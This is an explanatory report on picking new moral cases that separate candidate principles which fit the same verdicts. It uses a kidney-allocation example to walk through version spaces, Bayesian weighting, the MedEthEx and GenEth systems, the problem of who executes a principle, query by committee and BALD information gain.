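# Choosing new moral cases to decide between principles that fit the same verdicts

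## The problem: different principles, the same verdicts

In ethics, underdetermination occurs when two or more moral principles fit all the judgements a person has given so far. Someone may have judged a dozen situations consistently, yet nobody can tell from the answers which principle lies behind them, because several would have produced the same twelve. One remedy is to find a new situation for which those principles give different verdicts, ask the person what ought to happen in it, and drop the principles whose verdicts don't match the answer. Philosophers have long done this informally, with counterexamples. More recently, computer scientists have written it down as a procedure, partly to learn what people think about decisions such as who should get a donated kidney.

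In this report, a *case* is a described situation with options, about which we can ask a person what ought to happen. A *verdict* is a person's answer to one case. A *principle* is a general rule that yields a verdict on each case it covers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, which describes how people adjust judgements and principles to each other, distinguishes judgements, which can concern a single case, from principles, which always extend to more than one.

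The term underdetermination comes from the philosophy of science. Pierre Duhem and W. V. O. Quine argued that all the available evidence can leave open the choice between incompatible theories. Marius Baumann's *The Underdetermination of Moral Theories* applies the idea to ethics, with considered judgements about particular cases in place of scientific evidence. Underdetermination in this sense does not mean that principles are too vague to guide a decision, and it does not require disagreement. Even if everyone gave the same verdict on every case so far, the choice of principle could still be open.

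### One kidney, four principles

Researchers ask members of the public which of two patients should receive the only available donor kidney. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) reproduces one such comparison from an earlier study. Patient A works 10 hours a week, has three elderly dependents and has waited five years, while patient B works 30 hours, has no elderly dependents and has waited one year. Either would gain 25 years of life.

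Two attributes are enough to show the problem. Let a pair of numbers stand for each patient, first the life-years that the transplant would add and then the years that the patient has waited, so that (20, 5) is someone who would gain 20 years and has waited 5. A person has judged two cases:

- A (20, 5) against B (10, 3). Verdict: A.
- A (25, 7) against B (5, 1). Verdict: A.

Which principle is this person following? Here are four candidates:

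- *Gain*: the patient with the larger gain gets the kidney.
- *Wait*: the patient with the longer wait gets it.
- *Exception*: the patient with the larger gain gets it, unless the other patient has waited at least 5 years longer.
- *Score*: add the gain to twice the wait; the higher total gets it.

All four principles fit both verdicts. In each case A is ahead on gain and on waiting time, so Gain and Wait agree, the condition in Exception makes no difference, and Score gives A the higher total, 30 to 16 in the first case and 39 to 7 in the second. The four principles agree whenever one patient is ahead on both counts, so judging more cases like these would not help decide between them.

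### Why verdicts run out before principles do

The same problem arises beyond these four. A list of 100 possible cases with two options each has 2<sup>100</sup> complete patterns of answers, and each verdict removes half of the patterns that remain. Two verdicts therefore leave 2<sup>98</sup>, or roughly 3 followed by 29 zeros. Most of those patterns are too arbitrary for anyone to call a principle. Requiring sensible rules would exclude them, but it might not leave only one.

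Infinitely many sensible principles of a single simple form fit everything the person has said. The form is "gain plus *w* times the wait", where *w* is the number of life-years that a year of waiting is worth. Score is this rule with *w* = 2. The two verdicts require only that 20 + 5*w* exceed 10 + 3*w* and that 25 + 7*w* exceed 5 + *w*, and both hold for every *w* from zero upwards. But these principles differ about future patients. When *w* = 0, waiting time doesn't count, and when *w* = 50, it outweighs almost any difference in gain.

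Measuring fit more carefully does not help either. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) tries to learn written principles from people's choices between chatbot responses. One part of its method gives each candidate principle an accuracy, which is the number of choices it predicts correctly divided by the number to which it is relevant (plus a small constant that stops principles with very few relevant choices from scoring too well). The four kidney principles tie exactly on this measure because each predicts both choices correctly.

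Such ties occur in real data. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024) compressed sets of human choices between chatbot responses into short lists of principles, which they call constitutions. They warn that a list that performs well is rarely the only one that does, and that a principle's success in reproducing someone's choices does not show that the person used it. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*. Two language models each wrote a list of principles from the same collection of conversations. On choices held back for testing, one list reproduced 65.7% of people's preferences and the other 66.0%. Yet the first list focused on things like relationships and expressing understanding of the user's concern, and the second on practical advice and inviting the user to say more.

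This example is weaker than the kidney example in one respect, since both lists got about a third of the choices wrong, and Clifford and colleagues picked the pair because the two accuracies were so close. A written principle also needs an *executor*, meaning the person, program or language model that works out what it implies for a case. The executor here was a language model. Across their experiments, Clifford and colleagues found that a language model and a simple majority vote among the principles chose the same response only 73% of the time, even with the original method's principles held fixed. Some of the 66% may therefore be due to the executor. The kidney principles avoid this problem because they are arithmetic, so anyone who applies them correctly gets the same result.

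### Three new cases

The person needs a case in which a patient is ahead on one count and behind on the other. Here are three such cases, with what each principle implies.

| New case | Patient A | Patient B | Gain | Wait | Exception | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | (20, 1) | (10, 7) | A | B | B | B (22 to 24) |
| Case 2 | (15, 2) | (10, 6) | A | B | A | B (19 to 22) |
| Case 3 | (25, 1) | (5, 7) | A | B | B | A (27 to 19) |

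Each of these is a *discriminating case*, one on which the surviving principles imply different verdicts. Under Exception, the kidney in Case 2 still goes to the patient who would gain more, because B has waited only 4 years longer and the exception requires 5. In the other two cases B has waited 6 years longer and gets the kidney.

The answers to Cases 2 and 3 together show which of the four principles a person holds. Answering A to both leaves only Gain, A then B leaves Exception, B then A leaves Score, and B to both leaves Wait. No pair could do better, because two questions with two possible answers each can distinguish at most four principles. Other pairs do worse. Cases 1 and 2 cannot separate Wait from Score, and Cases 1 and 3 cannot separate Wait from Exception.

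The procedure identifies a principle only relative to the list of candidates. If the person answers B to Case 2 and A to Case 3, only Score survives, but in the wider family of rules those answers only narrow *w* to between 1.25 and about 3.33. The exact value of 2 comes from the list, not from the person's answers. The result can also be wrong. Someone who counts each year of waiting as four life-years will answer B to both cases, and the procedure will return Wait. But given a choice between A (30, 1) and B (5, 2), this person will choose A, by 34 to 13, while Wait implies B. This is *misspecification*, meaning that the person's actual way of judging was not among the candidates.

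Some rival views also agree on every possible case, so no new case can decide between them. One ethicist may favour Gain because it does the most good, another because all patients would accept it before knowing who among them will fall ill. If both reasons lead to the same rule, the two ethicists will agree on every kidney case. Baumann argues in *The Big Picture in Normative Ethics*, a later chapter of his book, that several well-known disputes are like this. Derek Parfit tried to show that the best versions of Kantian ethics, contractualism and consequentialism lead to the same principles. If he succeeded, no new thought experiment will divide those theories, though they still explain differently why acts are right. The same goes for attempts to recast a rival theory as a form of consequentialism by counting everything that matters in the rival theory as part of the value of outcomes.

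Baumann distinguishes this permanent kind of underdetermination from a transient kind, which new cases can end. He adds that the transient kind may come back, because an ethicist can often amend the theory that conflicts with a new verdict so that it fits again. For example, a defender of Gain who is faced with verdict B in Case 3 might add an exception for patients who have waited 6 years longer. Separating the two principles might then require another new case.

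### The loop

The procedure, in outline, goes round like this:

1. *Candidates.* Write down the principles under consideration, the candidate set.
2. *Score.* Rank the cases one could ask about by how strongly the remaining principles disagree about them.
3. *Case.* Take the highest-ranked case, or write a new one that would rank higher still.
4. *Answer.* Put the case to the person and record the verdict.
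5. *Update.* Drop the principles that predicted a different verdict, or give them less weight.
6. *Stop* when one principle remains, when no available case divides those that remain, or when the person has no more patience for questions. Otherwise return to the second step.

On the kidney list, the loop might start with Case 2, which splits the four principles evenly. If the verdict is B, it rules out Gain and Exception and leaves Wait and Score. Case 1 can't then decide between them, because both imply B, but Case 3 can. Starting with Case 1 could be faster, since a verdict of A would leave only Gain after one question. But a verdict of B would leave three principles and up to two more questions to ask.

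Keswani and colleagues outline the same loop for learning moral preferences: pick a comparison, get the response, add it to the data, find the hypothesis that best fits all the data so far, and repeat for a fixed number of rounds. The plain and clever versions differ only in the first step, where a program can pick the comparison at random or, in the clever version, choose it based on the previous answers.

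Choosing which case to ask about is called active learning. Machine-learning researchers developed it for situations in which unlabelled examples are plentiful but people have little time to label them. The crucial experiment is an older precedent. In 1850 Léon Foucault compared the speed of light in air and in water, because the wave theory of the day implied that light travels more slowly in water and the particle theory implied the reverse. He found that it travels more slowly in water. Duhem later objected that such an experiment decides only between the theories someone has thought of, and that the truth may be a third. The person who counts a year of waiting as four life-years follows such a third principle.

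Moral philosophers also use new cases to test principles. One case against the principle of maximising total happiness is the utility monster, a creature that gets so much more pleasure from everything than anyone else does that the principle would require giving it everything. A philosopher usually invents such a case to challenge one principle, and relies on ingenuity to find it. The loop ranks cases by how much the remaining principles disagree about them, and a program can do the ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions an approach in between, a "directed" form of reflective equilibrium that puts the cases into a sequence. The same entry reports a dispute about whether cases are enough. Norman Daniels held that principles need independent support from background theories, because otherwise they might match people's judgements only by accident. Michael DePaul's side replied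 that a large enough number of cases might weed out the accidental matches.

The first question about the loop is how fast it works, and how much faster than *random questioning*, which draws cases without regard to what the principles predict. Random questioning can waste many cases. If gain and waiting time are unrelated among patients, then in about half of all random pairs one patient is ahead on both, and the person's answer eliminates none of the four principles. But the kidney list has only four principles and two attributes, and the advantage of choosing cases over drawing them at random may not carry over to thousands of principles with ten attributes.

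The second question is whether the person's verdicts are stable, since dropping a principle after one wrong prediction makes sense only if the person would give the same verdict again. Keswani and colleagues list stable preferences, limited noise in the responses and a suitable set of hypotheses among the usual assumptions of active learning, and they doubt that moral judgement meets them. In some of their simulations, which deliberately broke these assumptions, chosen questions did no better than random ones, and sometimes did worse. The choice of cases may add to the difficulty. For someone who judges by Score, the two verdicts that did not decide between the principles were easy, at 30 to 16 and 39 to 7, but Case 1 is close, at 22 to 24.

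## Keeping track of the principles that survive

The simplest way to update the candidate set after each verdict is to cross out every principle that implied a different verdict. The remaining principles, which are consistent with every verdict so far, form the *version space*. On the kidney list, a verdict of B in Case 2 leaves only Wait and Score in the version space.

Mitchell (1977) set out this method in *Version Spaces* and discussed its use in Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned rules in chemical spectroscopy. The method finds every rule that fits the examples. It never has to backtrack because it keeps all of these rules instead of committing to one.

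### Two boundaries instead of a long list

A program can check four principles one by one, but not a family of many millions. If some rules in the family are more general than others, the program can store only the most specific and the most general of the surviving rules, because every rule between them also survives. For example, one family of rules like Exception gives the kidney to the patient with the larger gain, unless the other patient has waited at least *k* years longer and would gain at most *g* life-years less. If *k* is a whole number from 1 to 10 and *g* is a whole number from 1 to 25, the family has 250 rules. A rule is more general than another if its exception covers every case that the other's covers, and more. Lowering *k* or raising *g* makes a rule more general.

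Suppose someone answers B, A and A to the three discriminating cases. In Case 1, patient B has waited 6 years longer and would gain 10 fewer life-years, so the exception has to cover that combination. It must not cover Case 2 (4 years and 5 life-years) or Case 3 (6 years and 20 life-years).

| Verdict | What it requires | Most specific rule left | Most general rule left | Rules left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
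| None yet | | *k* = 10, *g* = 1 | *k* = 1, *g* = 25 | 250 |
| Case 1: B | *k* at most 6, *g* at least 10 | *k* = 6, *g* = 10 | *k* = 1, *g* = 25 | 96 |
| Case 2: A | *k* at least 5 | *k* = 6, *g* = 10 | *k* = 5, *g* = 25 | 32 |
| Case 3: A | *g* at most 19 | *k* = 6, *g* = 10 | *k* = 5, *g* = 19 | 20 |

A verdict for B widens the most specific rule just enough to include the case, and a verdict for A narrows the most general rule just enough to exclude it. In richer families of rules, either boundary can contain several rules, none more general than another.

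The boundaries also show which new cases can help decide between the rules. If the most specific rule makes an exception for a patient, all 20 rules do, and if the most general rule makes none, no rule does. The rules disagree only when the most general rule makes an exception and the most specific one does not. For example, 8 of the 20 rules make the exception for a patient who has waited 5 years longer and would gain 12 fewer life-years, and 12 do not.

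### One wrong answer

A serious weakness of elimination is that it can't recover from a mistaken answer. Suppose a person holds Exception but misreads Case 2 and answers B, which removes Exception. They then answer Case 3 as they meant to, with B, which removes Score. Only Wait is left, so the loop stops, and the result is the same as for someone who holds Wait. Later answers couldn't bring Exception back, because the method only removes principles.

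The risk of eliminating the right principle grows with the number of questions. The *flip rate* is the probability that a person's answer differs from the one their own principle implies. With a flip rate of 10%, the right principle survives ten questions with a probability of 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 35%, and twenty questions with a probability of about 12%.

*Generalizing Version Spaces* (Hirsh, 1994) extended the method to inconsistent data by intersecting version spaces instead of running Mitchell's elimination. Another way to handle inconsistent data is to give each principle a weight instead of crossing any out.

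### Weights instead of crossings-out

In the Bayesian version, each principle's weight is the probability that it is the right one, given the answers so far. After each answer, the update multiplies each weight by the probability that someone who holds that principle would have given that answer, then divides the results by their sum so that the weights again add up to 1. With a flip rate of 10%, the multiplier is 0.9 for a principle that implied the answer and 0.1 for one that did not.

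The four kidney principles start at 25% each. If the person answers B to Case 2, Wait and Score each get 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225, and Gain and Exception each get 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025. These sum to 0.5, so dividing each by 0.5 gives new weights of 45% each for Wait and Score and 5% each for Gain and Exception. Exception has lost most of its weight but has not been ruled out. The table follows the same person, who holds Exception and answered B by mistake, through Case 3 and two more cases of the same kind as Case 2: (15, 3) against (10, 7), and (20, 1) against (14, 5).

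| Answer | Gain | Wait | Exception | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Case 2: B (the slip) | 5% | 45% | 5% | 45% |
| Case 3: B | 1% | 81% | 9% | 9% |
| Third case: A | 5% | 45% | 45% | 5% |
| Fourth case: A | 9% | 9% | 81% | 1% |

After two answers, the weights favour the wrong principle by nine to one, but the next two answers reverse that. With equal starting weights, the result depends only on how many answers each principle matches. Each extra match multiplies a principle's odds against a rival by 9 (0.9 divided by 0.1). Exception ends with three matches out of four, Gain and Wait with two each, and Score with one. Elimination is the special case in which the flip rate is zero. At a flip rate of 50%, the answers carry no information, so the weights never change.

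The method depends on the assumed flip rate. Using a single rate of 10% assumes that people slip as often when choosing between 39 and 7 as between 22 and 24, though they probably slip more often on the second. It also assumes that slips are independent, but someone who misunderstands "years waited" will make the same mistake each time, and the weights will then settle on the wrong principle.

### Learning a principle from ethicists' cases

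Two early systems learned a moral principle from experts' verdicts. Each produced one principle and revised it as cases came in, without keeping a version space or weights.

*An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes MedEthEx, a program for a single type of dilemma. A competent adult patient refuses a recommended treatment, and a health worker must decide whether to accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The relevant duties are to prevent harm, to benefit the patient and to respect the patient's autonomy. For each action, an ethicist scores each duty from −2 (a serious violation) to +2 (fully satisfied). Trying again always scores −1 on autonomy. Accepting the refusal scores +2 if the patient's decision is fully autonomous and +1 if it is not, for instance because it rests on false information. The program then subtracts the scores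 of the worse action from those of the better one.

| Refused treatment | Reason for refusing | Verdict | Harm, benefit, autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic for an infection that is otherwise likely to kill | Long-standing religious beliefs | Accept | −4, −4, +3 |
| Drug that could only relieve symptoms of a virus | Untrue rumours that it is unsafe | Accept | 0, −2, +2 |
| Chemotherapy that would add a few months of life | Conviction that he has no cancer | Try again | +2, +2, −2 |
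| Safe surgery on a large facial growth | Resignation, probably due to depression | Try again | 0, +4, −2 |

The training set consisted of these four cases, out of 18 possible ones, and four negative examples that the researchers made by swapping the two actions. MedEthEx learned from them by inductive logic programming, which searches for logical rules that cover every positive example and no negative one. It produced a principle with four clauses, any one of which is enough to make an action preferable. Each clause sets a minimum for each of the three differences. Under the third, for example, an action is preferable if it does better on harm by at least 1 and worse on autonomy by at most 2, whatever the benefit. Under the four clauses together, the health worker should try again if the decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow any harm or deprive the patient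 of a large benefit.

Giving each duty a weight and adding up, as Score does, can't produce both the antibiotic and chemotherapy verdicts, whatever the weights. Let the weights on harm, benefit and autonomy be *a*, *b* and *c*, with *c* above zero. The antibiotic verdict requires 3*c* to exceed 4*a* + 4*b*. The chemotherapy verdict requires 2*a* + 2*b* to exceed 2*c*, so 4*a* + 4*b* must exceed 4*c*. Together these would make 3*c* greater than 4*c*, which is impossible when *c* is above zero. A candidate set of only weighted sums would leave out whatever principle these ethicists were using, at least on this way of scoring the cases.

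The four training cases do not single out the learned principle, which makes its success with them less impressive. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that other sets of clauses would cover the same cases, and that the software arrived at theirs by restricting as few duties as possible. A rival principle that also fits all four is to try again if the decision is not fully autonomous and the advantages of trying again on harm and benefit add up to at least 3. Suppose a false rumour leads a patient to refuse a treatment that would prevent some harm (an advantage of 2) but do nothing else for his quality of life. The learned principle implies trying again and the rival implies accepting the refusal, so a verdict on this case would decide between them.

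The later system, *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014), extends the method to other dilemmas. It starts from a principle so general that it covers every case, positive or negative, then raises the principle's minimums until it no longer covers any negative case. If this excludes a positive case, the program adds another clause to cover it. One example is whether an automatic system should take control of a car. In the first case, a driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object, and the ethicist's verdict is to leave the driver in control. The program narrows its principle to require a minimum of respect for the driver's autonomy. In the second case, a driver weaves in and out of the lane for no visible reason, and the verdict is to take control. Taking control would violate the new minimum, so the program adds a clause under which staying in the lane is sufficient by itself.

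When two cases have the same scores but opposite verdicts, GenEth detects the contradiction, and the ethicist then has to find a difference between the cases, either a feature that the scores left out or a wider range of degrees for an existing one. In the kidney example, if the person chose A (15, 2) over B (10, 6) on Monday and B over A on Tuesday, the ethicist would look for something that the two numbers leave out, such as elderly dependents. This is a good policy if both verdicts are right, and Anderson and Anderson make that a condition. If one verdict was a slip, though, the policy adds a feature to the theory to explain a mistake. Weighting has the opposite problem, because it attributes the contradiction to the flip rate even when a feature is missing.

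Neither system chooses its next case by comparing surviving principles. The MedEthEx researchers found or invented the dilemmas themselves, and used only those on which ethicists agree. That restriction could exclude useful cases, since ethicists may well disagree about a case on which two plausible principles give different verdicts. GenEth's help function suggests what type of case might refine the principle further, but the ethicist enters the cases. GenEth also holds only one principle at a time, so it cannot rank cases by how much rival principles disagree about them.

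Anderson and Anderson tested GenEth's principles by asking five ethicists 28 questions in four domains. The ethicists gave the same answer as the system 123 times out of 140 (88%), and a majority agreed with it on every question. However, 60% of the questions came from the training cases, and one of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed every time. Without her answers, agreement falls to 95 out of 112 (85%). The most contested domain was the MedEthEx dilemma about refused treatment.

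### A principle needs an executor

Once an ethicist has scored a case, anyone can apply the clauses of MedEthEx by arithmetic. The scoring takes judgement, for example about whether the man with the facial growth is too depressed to decide for himself. Applying a principle written in ordinary language is entirely a matter of such judgement. Suppose someone writes Exception as "the patient who would gain more gets the kidney, unless the other has waited much longer". In Case 2, B has waited 4 years longer. An executor who takes "much longer" to mean 3 years gives the kidney to B, and one who takes it to mean 5 years gives it to A. Until an executor settles what "much longer" means, this wording implies nothing about Case 2, so no answer to Case 2 can count for or against it.

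In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) call this interpretive ambiguity and compare it to judges reading the same statute differently. For instance, "Minimize harm" might cover only physical harm, or it might also cover emotional and reputational harm. In tests on 5,000 real chatbot conversations, they found that rewriting ambiguous rules and prescribing a method of interpretation each increased agreement among a panel of interpreters.

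Clifford and colleagues measured how much depends on the executor. They divided the work into three roles. The discoverer, a language model, proposes principles that might explain why people chose one chatbot response over another. The annotator, also a language model, applies each principle separately to each pair of responses and records which response it favours, or that it doesn't apply. The executor then combines the principles into one choice. The researchers ran this with six sets of models on three collections of human choices, and averaged the results over the 18 combinations.

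Clifford and colleagues kept the principles fixed and compared several ways of applying them, including a language-model judge that reads the whole list and picks a response, a majority vote among the principles, and a rule that follows whichever applicable principle has the best record. On pairs held back for testing, the judge agreed with the majority vote 73% of the time and with the best-record rule 71.0% of the time, whereas two coin tosses would agree 50% of the time. The judge matched 64.5% of the human choices, and the majority vote matched 60.7%. The researchers suspect that the judge fills gaps in the list with criteria of its own. When they discarded weak principles and rewrote middling ones using examples of cases where those principles had failed, the judge and the majority vote agreed 78.4% of the time and matched human choices almost equally often.

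In the kidney example, "prefer the patient who would gain more" and "prefer the patient who has waited longer" make a sensible list of two principles, but the list doesn't settle how to combine them. An executor that always puts the first principle first gives the same verdicts as Gain whenever the gains differ. One that puts waiting time first acts like Wait, and one that weighs the two principles against each other may act like Score. Since the list fits all three, relying on an executor brings back the underdetermination that the questions were supposed to remove.

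The same principle can lead to different verdicts depending on which model applies it. When two different models applied the same principle to the same pair of responses and both judged it relevant, they favoured the same response 72.2% of the time. Clifford and colleagues attribute a substantial part of the disagreement to real differences in how models read the text. But when one model applied the same principle twice, it gave the same verdict only 80.5% of the time, so noise within a single model could account for about two thirds of the disagreement.

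The verdicts a principle produces can also depend on which other principles are presented with it. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) asked six judge models whether 500 scenarios broke any of 57 rules adapted from OpenAI's published specification for its models. They gave the models each rule alone and then all the rules together. Depending on the model, 65% to 79% of the rules got significantly different verdicts in the two settings, almost always more lenient ones in the full set. The verdict on a whole set of rules conflicted with the separate verdicts in roughly 10% to 30% of scenarios when the set had two rules, and in 40% to 80% when it had all 57. Part of that increase may arise because a larger set gives more chances for a stray finding of a violation, and one is enough to create a conflict. It is harder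 to explain the more lenient verdicts on individual rules this way.

When two written principles seem to disagree about a case, the disagreement may come from differences between executors, or between runs of the same executor. A verdict might therefore eliminate a principle that the executor misread. Executor errors also reduce how much each verdict should shift the weights. Suppose the person's flip rate is 10% and the executor independently misapplies the principle 10% of the time. The recorded prediction of the right principle will match the person's answer if neither errs or both do, which has a probability of 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. A correct prediction then multiplies the odds by 0.82 divided by 0.18, or about 4.6, instead of the 9 it would be without executor errors.

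An easy precaution is to apply each principle on its own, several times and with more than one executor, before asking the person anything. If the principle "unless the other has waited much longer" gives A half the time and B half the time in Case 2, its wording is at fault, and someone should rewrite it before putting Case 2 to the person. It also helps to treat the principle and its executor as a pair, which is how Clifford and colleagues recommend evaluating such lists. The principle that survives the questions is then a sentence as read by a particular model.

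### When the right principle is not on the list

The answers B, A and A to the three discriminating cases fit 20 of the rules with two open numbers, but none of the original four rules. Gain fails on Case 1, Wait and Score on Case 2, and Exception on Case 3. If those four were the only candidates, elimination would leave an empty version space. *Learning as Refining the Hypothesis Space*, a section of a textbook on artificial intelligence, warns that this happens easily.

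An empty version space makes it obvious that something is wrong, but weights can hide the same failure because they always add up to 1. With equal starting weights and a flip rate of 10%, the answers B, A and A leave Gain, Exception and Score at about 32% each and Wait at 4%. This looks as if the person just hasn't been asked enough questions. But the problem is misspecification, which more questions don't fix. As the answers accumulate, the weight will usually concentrate on whichever of the four principles best matches them, even though the person doesn't hold it.

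One check is how well the leading principle fits the answers in absolute terms. With a flip rate of 10%, the right principle should match about 27 of 30 answers. If the best candidate matches only 20, the misses need another explanation, because the chance of so many slips is about 1 in 2,200. The right principle may not be among the candidates, the person may slip more often than assumed, or the executor may be misreading the text. The pattern of misses helps to distinguish these. If they are scattered, noise is more likely, but if they all involve a large sacrifice of life-years, they suggest that the person has a limit that none of the candidates contains.

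Another check is to add a candidate called "none of these", which gives either answer a probability of 50%. If it and the four kidney principles each start at 20%, it leads with 33% after the answers B, A and A, ahead of three principles at about 21% each. After B, A and B, the answers Exception implies, Exception has 76% and "none of these" has 13%. The extra candidate can signal that the list is incomplete, but it doesn't favor either answer for the next patient.

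Predicting verdicts on new cases requires some restriction on the form of the rules, and every restriction risks leaving out the true rule. Without one, all 2<sup>100</sup> patterns of verdicts on 100 cases are candidates, and for any case not yet judged, exactly half of the surviving patterns give verdict A and half give B. Clifford and colleagues prove that a decision tree, which branches on the answers to a series of questions, needs at least 2<sup>15</sup> = 32,768 end points to represent a majority vote among 31 principles. A tree representing a strict order of priority among the same principles needs only 63. Someone who limits the candidates to small, readable trees therefore unintentionally excludes people who decide by counting considerations.

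The set of candidate principles can be closed, meaning it is fixed before the first question, or open, meaning new principles can be added along the way. A closed set makes the result easy to interpret as the best of a known list, and it prevents anyone from rescuing a favourite principle by amending it after an answer counts against it. An open set makes it possible to recover from a poor initial list. GenEth is open because the ethicist can add features as cases come in. Some recent programs also use a language model to propose new principles.

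A principle added late should not get full credit for fitting earlier verdicts, because someone wrote it to fit them. For the person who answered B, A and A, one might add the rule that a patient who has waited at least 5 years longer gets the kidney if this sacrifices no more than 15 life-years. It fits all three answers, but so do 19 other rules of the same form, with limits from 10 to 19 life-years. The new rule's weight has to depend on how well it fits cases that nobody had judged when it was written.

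## Scoring a case by how much the principles disagree about it

To rank the cases it could ask about, a program needs a score for how strongly the surviving principles disagree about each one. The simplest way to get one is to count each principle's verdict as a vote.

### Counting votes

*Query by committee* chooses the next question by how strongly a group of surviving hypotheses disagrees about its answer. Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky introduced the method in *Query by Committee* (1992). They draw an even number of hypotheses at random from the version space and look for a question that splits them evenly between two answers. If the committee is large, either answer rules out about half of the version space. The kidney list is short enough that the committee can include every principle. Cases 2 and 3 split the four principles two against two, and Case 1 splits them one against three.

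One of their illustrations is the game of high-low, in which a player guesses a hidden number and is told only whether each guess is too high or too low. Finding out how many life-years a year of waiting is worth to someone works the same way. That number is the *w* in "gain plus *w* times the wait". Suppose earlier answers have narrowed *w* to between 1.25 and 3.33. If every value in that range is equally likely, the best guess is the middle, about 2.29. Asking the person to choose between A (20, 1) and B (4, 8) tests that guess. B has waited 7 years longer but would gain 16 fewer life-years, so B gets the kidney only if *w* is above 16/7, which is about 2.29.

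*Vote entropy* turns the split into a number. If a share *v* of the committee implies verdict A and the rest imply B, it is

−*v* log<sub>2</sub> *v* − (1 − *v*) log<sub>2</sub> (1 − *v*).

This equals 1 for an even split, 0.81 for one against three and 0 for a unanimous committee.

*Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm* (Freund, Seung and colleagues, 1997) analyses a version that needs only two committee members and no ranking. The program takes random cases one at a time, draws two surviving hypotheses at random for each, and asks the person about the case only if the two disagree. They disagree with probability 2*v*(1 − *v*), which is 50% for Case 2, 37.5% for Case 1 and zero for a case on which all four principles agree. The method takes little computation, but it may ask about Case 1 before Case 2 just because Case 1 came up first. It also slows down as it learns,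 because the surviving hypotheses disagree about fewer cases. Freund and colleagues found that the time needed to find a case that divides the hypotheses grows in inverse proportion to the remaining error.

A simple vote also leaves out the weights. At a flip rate of 10%, the answers B and B to Cases 2 and 3 leave Wait with 81% of the weight, yet a vote among the four principles would still count Case 2 as an even split. Argamon-Engelson and Dagan (2011), in *Committee-Based Sample Selection For Probabilistic Classifiers*, avoid this by drawing committee members in proportion to their probability given the answers so far. Wait would then make up about four-fifths of the committee. Argamon-Engelson and Dagan tested several versions of the method on labelling the words in English sentences as nouns, verbs and so on. All of them greatly reduced the number of labels people had to supply, and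 a committee of two did very well.

### Counting bits

A more exact score asks how much an answer would reduce the uncertainty about which principle is right. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, took the measure of uncertainty from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. It is called entropy, and for principles with weights *p*<sub>1</sub>, *p*<sub>2</sub> and so on it is

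*H* = −(*p*<sub>1</sub> log<sub>2</sub> *p*<sub>1</sub> + *p*<sub>2</sub> log<sub>2</sub> *p*<sub>2</sub> + …).

Entropy, measured in bits, is 1 for two equally likely principles, 2 for four, and 0 when one principle is certain. The *expected information gain* of a question is the entropy before the answer minus the average entropy after it, weighted by the probability of each possible answer.

Suppose first that the person never slips. The four kidney principles start with equal weights, so the entropy is 2 bits. Either answer to Case 2 leaves two principles, with an entropy of 1 bit, so the gain is 1 bit. In Case 1, answer A has a 25% probability and leaves only Gain, with an entropy of 0 bits. Answer B has a 75% probability and leaves three principles, with an entropy of log<sub>2</sub> 3, or 1.585 bits. The average entropy after the answer is 0.75 × 1.585 = 1.19 bits, so the gain is 0.81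 bits.

These numbers match the ones from vote entropy because the two scores are identical when the weights are equal and nobody makes a mistake.

With a flip rate of 10%, each answer gives less information because it might be a slip. If the answer to Case 2 is B, the weights become 45%, 45%, 5% and 5%, which have an entropy of 1.47 bits. An answer of A swaps which principles get the high weights, but the entropy is the same. The gain is therefore 2 − 1.47 = 0.53 bits, compared with 0.41 bits for Case 1.

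There is a quicker way to get these figures. Learning the answer reduces uncertainty about the principle by exactly as much, on average, as learning the principle would reduce uncertainty about the answer. So the expected information gain is also

*H*(answer) − average of *H*(answer, given a principle).

The first term is the uncertainty of the pooled prediction, which combines the predictions of all the principles according to their weights. The second is how uncertain the answer would still be if the right principle were known. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, call this form Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, or BALD. BALD takes much less computing than the original form because it needs only the current weights, not a new set for every possible answer to every possible question. The entropy of a yes-or-no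 answer is also much easier to calculate than the entropy of a large set of hypotheses.

For Case 1, the pooled probability of A is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3, which gives an entropy of 0.88 bits. Given any one principle, the answer still has a 10% chance of being a slip, so its entropy is 0.47 bits. The difference is 0.41 bits, as before.

The program has to recalculate the scores after each answer. If the person answers B to Case 2, Case 3 would then yield 0.53 bits. Case 1 would yield only 0.12, because Gain, the only principle that implies A in Case 1, would have lost most of its weight. Asking Case 2 again would yield 0.21 bits, more than Case 1, because a repeated answer would make it less likely that the first was a slip. This holds only if the second answer is independent of the first, and someone who remembers the first answer may simply repeat it.

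### When every principle is unsure

*Uncertainty sampling* selects the case whose answer is least predictable. It is simpler than BALD because it uses only the first of BALD's two terms, but it can select a case whose answer would teach us nothing.

Take two patients who would each gain 15 years and have each waited 4 years. None of the four principles favours either patient, so suppose that someone who holds any of them would pick at random. The table compares this tie with three earlier cases, using equal weights and a flip rate of 10%.

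| Case | Chance of answer A | Uncertainty of pooled prediction | Average uncertainty given a principle | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 2 | 50% | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Case 1 | 30% | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| (20, 5) against (10, 3) | 90% | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |
| The tie | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

Uncertainty sampling ranks the tie equal to Case 2 and above Case 1. BALD scores it zero, because knowing the person's principle would not make the answer any easier to predict. Argamon-Engelson and Dagan make the same point with a coin that lands heads 55% of the time. A program that has learned this will always predict heads and be wrong 45% of the time, and more flips won't lower that error rate.

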